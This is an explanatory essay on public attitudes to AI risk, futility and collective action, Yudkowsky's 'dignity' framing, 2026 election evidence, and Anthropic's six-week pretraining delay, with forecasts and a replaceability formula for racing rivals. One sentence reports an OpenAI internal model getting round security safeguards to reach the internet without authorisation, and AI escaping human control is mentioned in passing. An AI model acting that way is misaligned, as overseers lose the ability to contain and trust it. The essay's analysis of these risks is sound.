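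In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 13% said they had a great deal or quite a bit. About 61% wanted more control, up six percentage points from 2024. But the question was about AI in people's own lives, such as a chatbot answering calls at their bank. Someone could feel unable to avoid the chatbot and still think voters can influence what AI companies build.

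Many people also believe that advanced AI is inevitable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds the best people at almost every mental task. Of the respondents, 75% expected expert-level AI to be developed and 15% expected it to be prevented. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. The descriptions named companies that were working on such systems, which may have made the systems seem more likely to be built.

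Despite this expectation, most people wanted to intervene. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. At least three in ten adults must have both expected superhuman AI and supported a pause, given how large both groups were.

The researchers also scored respondents on how much they knew about what AI could already do.

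| Knowledge of AI | Expected superhuman AI to be developed | Thought possible extinction a good reason not to develop it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 79% |
| Moderate | 66% | 65% |
| Low | 54% | 48% |

People with high scores were the most likely to expect superhuman AI and the most likely to support stronger regulation. If expecting superhuman AI generally made people give up, we would expect these people to support regulation less. However, the groups also differed in age and education. Agreeing with a policy in a survey also takes little effort, so someone who supports a pause may still see no point in protesting.

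### Why worried people might not act

A feeling of futility is only one of several possible reasons for inaction. These reasons can look alike to an observer but require different remedies.

| Reason for inaction | How to recognise it | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the risk | The person thinks a catastrophe very unlikely | Better evidence about the danger |
| Other priorities | The person takes the danger seriously but cares more about other problems | Evidence that AI affects those problems too |
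| Not knowing what to do | The person wants to help but cannot name a useful action | A specific request |
| Trust in others | The person expects companies or the government to deal with it | Evidence that they are not doing so |
| Real lack of influence | The person's low estimate of an action's effect is accurate | A more effective action |
| False sense of futility | The person underestimates the effect, or knows it and still feels that acting is useless | Accurate information, or a different way of presenting the problem |

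Doubt probably explains a good deal, since most voters in Jain's survey did not say that extinction was likely. Other priorities matter even among those who did. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. While 27% thought extinction likely, 25% thought so without naming AI. This means roughly one in 13 of the people who expected extinction named AI, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Expecting extinction therefore made surprisingly little difference to how people ranked AI.

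Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. A sense of futility could produce the same answers, because voters may not prioritize a problem they think nobody can solve. Asking for only two issues also leaves out people who would have put AI third.

Trust in others is a less convincing explanation. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Labow reports that 39% thought neither main party could handle AI well, and Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Few of these people can be relying on someone else to solve the problem. Their distrust could make action feel more futile, if they think nobody in power will listen.

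Some people may not know where to direct their efforts. Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development* a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured careful development, but there was little agreement about who should regulate it. Someone who says "there's nothing I can do" may mean that no action would work, or only that they can't think of one. Party politics may be another obstacle. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI makes it harder to mobilise people.

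To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people how likely they think a catastrophe is, how they rank it, whom they trust, what actions they know of and what they have done. They could also ask what one letter to a legislator would achieve, and what 10,000 would. Someone who thinks 10,000 letters would matter but one would not doubts that their own letter would be pivotal, while someone who thinks even 10,000 would achieve nothing doubts collective efficacy and needs a different kind of evidence.

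Existing research on AI risk tends not to examine whether people believe their own actions would help. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI down, but does not include this belief as a predictor.

### What experiments have tested

In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, ran an experiment in which people read short texts where experts predicted that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group saw no date. According to UC Merced, those who read that AI breakthroughs were imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that they were distant. This casts doubt on the idea that urgency alone will move people to act, but none of the texts suggested that readers could or could not prevent the threat.

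Concern can change more easily in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk. Their median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. After the talk, 96% agreed that the danger should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. The audience was interested enough to attend, and the reported changes don't show whether people felt more able to reduce the risk.

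One set of experiments used information about efficacy to persuade people. In the first study in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with a persuasive AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign an assigned petition. A second study compared eight strategies, including telling people about the impact of signing. If researchers used this approach with petitions about AI risk and measured people's expectations beforehand, they could test whether worried people hold back because signing seems useless.

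Some communication experts already assume that fatalism is a problem. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI for the public good. The researchers tried out different framings in 100 short interviews, half in 2022 and half in 2024, and in other tests. Their advice mainly concerns social harms such as bias, which people can reduce one system at a time, so it may not apply to extinction.

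The evidence that belief in inevitability discourages action comes mostly from how people talk about AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but dismissed attempts to pause its development as unfeasible. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues more broadly that treating AI's path as fixed narrows the range of policies people consider. That seems plausible, but a senator who opposes a pause for other reasons can also call it impossible, as with governments' arguments about climate policy.

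No published experiment appears to have made people aware of harm from AI that nobody can prevent and then measured whether they did less about harm they could prevent, so pseudo-inefficacy in its original sense remains untested for AI risk.

### One outcome for everyone

Such an experiment would be harder to design than the one with Ofelo, because an action against extinction can only change the probability that everyone dies. Many other harms from AI have separate victims. A bank, for example, can protect one customer from an AI-assisted scam even if thousands of others lose money.

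People can still see their contribution as a drop in the bucket, but they compare it with the total risk rather than the number of victims. Someone who lowers that risk slightly gets none of the feedback that comes with feeding a child. If the catastrophe never happens, it probably would not have happened even without their effort, and if it does happen, the effort will seem to have failed.

There is also a mathematical difference. The six children did not affect the value of feeding Ofelo, but a danger that nobody can prevent does affect the value of preventing another. Suppose that either of two independent dangers would kill everyone, the first with probability *a* and the second with probability *b*:

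chance of surviving both = (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose a campaign can cut the risk of death from one danger, *a*, from 2% to 1% but can do nothing about the risk from a second, *b*. The campaign adds less to the chance of survival when *b* is higher, because people saved from the first danger may still die from the second. The gain is one percentage point if *b* is zero, 0.9 points if *b* is 10%, and only 0.1 points if *b* is 90%.

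Some discouragement would therefore be reasonable, and an experiment could test whether people are more discouraged than they should be. Participants might evaluate a programme that prevents AI-assisted attacks with engineered viruses, and half of them might also read about a separate 10% risk of extinction that the programme cannot affect. If the people who read about the extra risk valued the programme about 10% less than the others did, they would be reasoning correctly. If they valued it only half as much, or agreed that it was nearly as useful but no longer wanted to support it, that would be something like pseudo-inefficacy.

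### "Death with Dignity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began studying how to make advanced AI safe long before most companies took an interest. By April 2022 he had concluded that humanity was almost certain to fail, and on April Fools' Day he published a post, often called "Death with Dignity", about how to keep working in that situation. The post ends with a half-joking exchange about whether it was a prank, but his pessimism was genuine.

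His problem was one of motivation. If the chance of survival is close to zero, even doubling it leaves it close to zero, and people who care only about whether humanity survives may see little reason to try. Yudkowsky suggested that they aim for "dignity" instead, which he measured by the log-odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival:

odds = p / (1 − p)

dignity gained, in bits = log₂ (new odds / old odds)

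An action that doubles the odds counts as one bit, however small the initial odds. The table shows the effect of one bit at different starting points.

| Chance of survival before | After gaining one bit | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 650 million |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 78 million |
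| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 | 800,000 |

The change in the last row is tiny in percentage points, but on Yudkowsky's scale it counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. Bits also add up, so starting from 0.01%, ten bits would raise the chance of survival to about 9%, and 13 would raise it to 45%. Yudkowsky acknowledged that enough dignity could mean survival, though he did not expect people to earn that much.

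Yudkowsky also meant the idea as a guard against wishful thinking. People who find the truth unbearable may assume that something convenient will happen, because otherwise everyone is doomed anyway. He warned that they rarely stop at one assumption. Someone who relies on five independent pieces of luck, each with a 10% chance, is planning for a situation that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of arising. He thought people who believed their case was desperate might also lie or act unethically, which would make survival less likely.

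When the effects of actions on survival are known, maximizing dignity leads to the same choice as maximizing the chance of survival, because whatever raises the probability most also raises the log-odds most. The two measures can favor different choices when a plan is a gamble. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a plan is equally likely to raise it to 5% or lower it to 0.01%. On average, the plan raises the chance to about 2.5%, but it lowers the log-odds by about two bits, because the possible gain is 2.4 bits and the possible loss is 6.7. A person who took the dignity score literally would reject this plan, even though it more than doubles humanity's chance of survival on average. Yudkowsky intended dignity as an emotional reframing of the goal of survival, not a replacement for it, so it works best as motivation and not as a formula for decisions under uncertainty.

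The score is also a poor guide to how much effort to make. A one-bit gain saves over 1,600 times as many lives in expectation when the chance of survival starts at 50% as when it starts at 0.01%. Yudkowsky accepted this. He had worked hardest when he thought the chances were closer to even, and allowed himself to ease off later.

Some readers objected that the phrase would make people give up. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish found it demotivating and depressing, even if Yudkowsky was right about the danger. In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still win a losing game, and playing to them means acting so that you would win if one came up. This framing keeps survival as the goal, but it may tempt people to make the convenient assumptions Yudkowsky warned about. Different people may well find different framings motivating, and nobody seems to have tested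 the two against each other.

A more basic objection is that Yudkowsky's premise of near-certain failure may be wrong. Most people working on AI safety in 2022 were much more hopeful than he was. If they were right, a worried person needed a better estimate of the risk more than a way to cope with despair. A prediction of near-certain failure can also be self-fulfilling.

Another limitation of the log-odds scale is that it makes progress on a nearly hopeless problem look worthwhile without making one person's part in that progress look any larger. Contributing a millionth of a bit when the chance of survival is 50% saves about 1,400 lives in expectation, but a millionth of a bit still sounds like nothing. The expected number of lives saved is more informative for someone discouraged by how small their contribution seems, if anyone can estimate that number.

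By 2025, Yudkowsky was putting more emphasis on politics. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. They urged governments to reach an international agreement to stop the development of superhuman AI and monitor the computer chips it requires. They also asked readers to contact their elected representatives and support lawful protest. They argued that people can avoid the disaster in the title by not building the technology. Someone can therefore believe that no engineer will make superhuman AI safe in time and still have a strong sense of collective efficacy. One reader's letter cannot produce a treaty, but it may encourage other people to write.

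### Evidence that public action worked

Voters' clearest recent successes in influencing AI came in local votes on data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI systems. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states in November 2026, 40 of which went against the industry. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a warning by the bank Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

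It is less certain that the votes reduced the risk of a catastrophe. People can oppose a data centre because of noise, water use or electricity bills without worrying about extinction. A company that cannot build in one county may build in another or go abroad. The votes are good evidence that public action can affect the industry, but weaker evidence that it makes AI safer.

AI's influence on the elections to Congress is harder to establish. Democrats won both houses, and Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more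 people said the same about other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. Voters can name several major factors, so the 56% does not show how many would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue.

The evidence from campaign spending is similarly mixed. Gage reports that super PACs focused on AI, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $72.3 million. About $27.9 million came from groups that favour lighter regulation and $44.4 million from their opponents. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Tomorrow Together, which supports regulation, won all six races in which it spent money. That record is less impressive if the candidates it opposed were going to lose anyway in a Democratic landslide.

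Earlier results were less encouraging for both sides. In June, after 35 elections, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes two results from that month. Alex Bores, a New York candidate who favoured regulation, lost. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state senate contest.

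Public opinion may also have influenced the industry before anyone voted. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), AI super PACs changed their tactics in response to a backlash from both parties' supporters. Writing the morning after the election, Hashim expects companies to soften their opposition to regulation, and thinks Congress will probably pass a law in early 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory testing of the most powerful models. This is only a forecast, and the bill would still need President Donald Trump's signature.

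When a measure passed by thousands of votes, no single vote decided the result. But the few people who put the measure on the ballot may have been decisive, because without them there would have been no vote. So a worried person may be right that one more vote is unlikely to matter, but wrong to conclude that organising is useless.

Researchers could also learn from the ballot measures by comparing people in towns that restricted data centres with people in similar towns that held no vote, ideally using surveys from before and after November. If a sense of futility had been holding people back, a visible success should make them more willing to write, donate or protest about other dangers from AI. If their confidence rose but their behaviour stayed the same, competing priorities or doubts about the risk would be more likely to explain their inaction.

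## AI risk: companies, rivals and a six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, announced that the company would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days. If they are right, people who thought the delay would gain the world very little time were correct. But companies building advanced AI also claim more generally that holding back is pointless because a rival would build the same system anyway, which is true only under certain conditions.

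### What Anthropic did

The delay affects pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to safety-related work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

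He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents these measures as first steps towards rules that Amodei wants governments to impose on every leading developer. The rules include compulsory testing, outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He opposes it because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that careful developers can make it safe.

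Amodei thinks one company can influence the others by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. On this view, much of the value of a voluntary measure comes from how rivals respond to it.

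### Two or three days out of 42

The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours much slower AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days for the postponement of dangerous capabilities. As a share of the six weeks, that is:

2 / 42 ≈ 5%

3 / 42 ≈ 7%

The group's model predicts when AI will reach certain milestones, including the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Reaching it takes a certain amount of effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to estimate this amount from how much AI already speeds up engineers. If engineers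 work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The forecasters estimate how long this gain takes to double and project it forward.

The estimate for Anthropic assumes that research continues during the six weeks. The company's staff can keep improving their methods with existing models and use the better methods when training starts in January. The main loss is the extra help the new model would have given them. Gould and Bostock (2026) argue similarly in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that waiting periods have a limited effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

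A rough calculation, much simpler than the group's model, shows how a 42-day delay can set a company back by only two or three days. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster. Work that takes Anthropic 42 days without the model would take 42 / 1.06 ≈ 39.6 days with it, so the company loses about 2.4 days. If the model would double the speed of research, the loss would be 21 days. The effect of a delay therefore depends heavily on how much of the research AI is doing.

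Forecasters have also modelled the waiting periods.

| Measure | Milestone postponed | Median or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
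| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |

The waiting periods have a larger effect mainly because they recur, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. These forecasts aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Even if the true effect were three times as large, that delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by about a week.

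### What the estimate leaves out

The forecast is about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how well prepared people will be for them. If 100 people worked on safety for only the six weeks of the delay, they would do more than 11 years' worth of one person's work. That work might make the next model safer or harder to steal. Moving those people to safety should also slow Anthropic's work on capabilities, which Lifland's figure leaves out because it covers only the pretraining delay.

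Two or three days could also be worth having in themselves. Suppose that postponing dangerous capabilities by a year would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point, and that shorter delays help in proportion. A delay of 2.5 days would then save:

2.5 / 365 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 550,000 expected lives

Nobody knows whether one percentage point is close to right. The assumption that a short delay reduces the risk in proportion to its length is also doubtful, because Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. If a shorter slowdown did nothing, a few days would matter only as part of a much longer one. A full estimate would also subtract the harm from delaying AI's benefits, such as treatments for diseases that kill people every day. But dismissing the delay only because two or three days is a tiny part of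 the time needed would be drop-in-the-bucket thinking.

The reactions of other companies and of governments could matter more than anything Anthropic does directly. Suppose the announcement made it one percentage point more likely that they would reach an agreement postponing dangerous capabilities by a year:

0.01 × 365 days ≈ 3.7 days

This indirect effect is larger than the direct one, even though a one-point change would be too small for anyone to detect. But the announcement would do more harm than good if legislators concluded that companies could be trusted to slow themselves down, and a law with the same effect became one percentage point less likely.

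### Too small, or a start?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was scornful. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he puts Anthropic's new speed at 85 km/h. He calculates that the 14-day waits would gain humanity 84 days if AI escaped human control after six more generations of models and nobody made any progress during the waits.

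Lifland is more welcoming, but also wants Anthropic to go much further. Both object that these measures are too small because they believe larger ones would work, not because they think restraint is futile.

Other critics doubted that Anthropic had shown any real restraint. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's explanation on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the later stages of training, in which case the delay might be part of its normal cycle. Another replied that such a public pause would be hard to fake, because an employee would probably expose it.

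In the explanation, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the forecast is right, the delay will set Anthropic's research back only a few days. It may do more commercial harm, because the company will have to wait longer to sell a stronger model. Investors did not seem alarmed. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

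There are some signs of coordination. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI's leaders published their own essay later the same day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a simple version of his proposal would help, though less than other ways of slowing development.

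Anthropic's delay probably did not cause much of this. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI's essay of 30 November appeared so soon after Amodei's that OpenAI had probably already begun work on it. Amodei's first call to slow down, in September, may have had more influence. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it by that evening. But a company gives up very little by agreeing, so a rival delaying its own training to match Anthropic's would be much better evidence of influence.

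### "Someone else will build it"

In that September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Governments hear the same argument about China. It resembles the US Environmental Protection Agency's past argument that growing Chinese emissions would offset American cuts. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a long American pause might let China take the lead.

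In July 2026, 1,386 people who worked at leading AI companies described the same pressure when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, rather than concluding that slowing down is impossible.

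Arguments about rivals often combine two different claims. The first is that restraint changes nothing, because another company will build the same system. The second is that restraint makes matters worse, because the other company will be less careful. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes the second claim. He argues that AI companies need a lead over their competitors to take costly precautions, and that if the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) Someone who believes this thinks the leading company's choice matters a great deal, rather than being futile, and that stopping would be the wrong choice.

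The writer Scott Alexander started a long argument about this in late 2026 with an essay against "SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying he would prefer a pause that includes governments and every company or, failing that, one among the companies most concerned about safety. The dispute is about what to do if neither pause can be arranged. Alexander wants to keep open the option of letting the more careful companies race ahead, use their lead to make their systems safer, and release those systems only when less careful rivals are about to catch up.

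Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same thing as openly seeking to dominate the world with AI. In both cases, people decide that they are the good side and therefore have to build dangerous technology quickly. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) presumes, contrary to Alexander, that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue.

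### What a rival would do instead

A simple calculation shows what these disagreements depend on. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a dangerous system:

risk removed by refraining = r − (q × s)

Here *r* is the chance of catastrophe if the company builds the system, *q* is the chance that someone else will build it if the company does not, and *s* is the chance of catastrophe if someone else does.

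The LessWrong commenter RogerDearnaley suggested figures that would make stopping alone a bad choice. A company might put the chance of things going well at 80% if it developed AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival did. That makes *r* 20% and *s* 40%. The table compares this case with one in which the rival is equally careful.

| Chance that someone else builds it (*q*) | Risk removed if the rival is equally careful | Risk removed if the rival is less careful |
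|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 points | −20 points |
| 90% | 2 points | −16 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 0 points |
| 25% | 15 points | 10 points |

If an equally careful rival is certain to build the system just as soon, refraining achieves nothing. This is real inefficacy, and a company that recognises it is reasoning correctly. If the chance is only 90%, someone else will probably still build the system, but refraining lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that saves 160 million lives in expectation.

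If the rival is less careful, refraining can make a catastrophe more likely. The answer then depends on how much safer the company really is, which companies judge poorly. Two companies could each estimate their own risk at 20% and the other's at 40%. They can't both be right, but each could use the formula to justify racing the other.

The formula also leaves out time. If a company stops and a rival builds the same system three months later, people still have three more months to prepare. If American companies are only a few months apart, the leader could delay the system by a few months by stopping, while a company behind the leader might not delay it at all. If all the American companies stopped, the delay would equal their lead over China, which is six to twelve months, provided that Chinese companies kept going at the same speed.

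If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might slow down too, because they would have less to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They may also steal American models and algorithms. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls, which would make little sense if nothing could affect China's progress. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also thinks the American lead is long enough to allow for reasonable precautions.

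Lifland does not think the lead is long enough for everything that needs to be done. He wants the United States to pause development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious about an international agreement. If China refused, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

### If every company believes it

The chance that someone else will build a dangerous system depends partly on what other companies believe. Suppose there are five equally careful companies. One is deciding whether to refrain, and each of the other four will build the system with probability *b*, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

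q = 1 − (1 − b)⁴

With a 20% risk of catastrophe if anyone builds the system, the results are:

| Chance that each rival builds it (*b*) | Chance that at least one does (*q*) | Risk removed by refraining |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.002 points |
| 50% | 94% | 1.3 points |
| 20% | 59% | 8.2 points |
| 0% | 0% | 20 points |

If all five companies expect someone else to build the system, all five build it, and each is right that refraining alone would have achieved nothing. Together they create a 20% risk they could have avoided. This can happen even if none of them feels discouraged or misjudges anything. With the same technology, the companies would be just as right to refrain if they expected the others to do so.

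The table also shows how hard it is to solve this problem by persuading companies one at a time. Even if each rival is only 20% likely to go ahead, the chance that at least one will is 59%. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that a pause is infeasible can also be self-fulfilling if it stops companies and governments from trying to arrange one.

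Real companies watch one another, so a company doesn't have to guess what its rivals would do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others do not follow. If its rivals keep racing, the company loses only the time it spent waiting. Rivals that prefer a pause to a race have a reason to join, because otherwise the pause will end. Irving also sees conditional promises as difficult because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another's intentions, which they rarely do.

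Amodei expects pretraining to start in January and did not offer to wait longer if other companies joined in, so Anthropic's delay is not a conditional pause. Rivals may copy the delay because they admire it or because doing so helps them recruit, but this would not extend Anthropic's.

Some companies might prefer to keep developing more powerful AI even if everyone else stopped, because the only company still doing so could make a fortune. A conditional pause would not change their minds, but a law could. It would slow every American company at once, lowering *q* in a way that no single company can.

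### The commercial reasons

A company that sells AI has an interest in concluding that stopping would do no good. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf did not think companies in this position should set their own speed, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

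Amodei's approach to safety also suits Anthropic's business. He acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety practices. He thinks even the best of those practices are far from adequate.

A company with billions of dollars at stake may overestimate how likely its rivals are to go ahead and how reckless they would be, so outsiders have good reason to check those two estimates in its replaceability calculation. A commercial motive does not make the company's argument wrong, though, and the calculation gives the same answer whoever does it with the same estimates. Companies can also profit from restraint, which may help them attract staff and customers. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given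 up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission.

As with governments' arguments about emissions, none of this shows how anyone at Anthropic feels. Amodei has said publicly that people's choices largely determine how dangerous AI will be, which is not an admission of helplessness. Evidence of pseudo-inefficacy would have to come from how the decision was made, for example if executives had agreed that a longer delay would make people safer but dropped the idea because it felt pointless when they could not stop their competitors.
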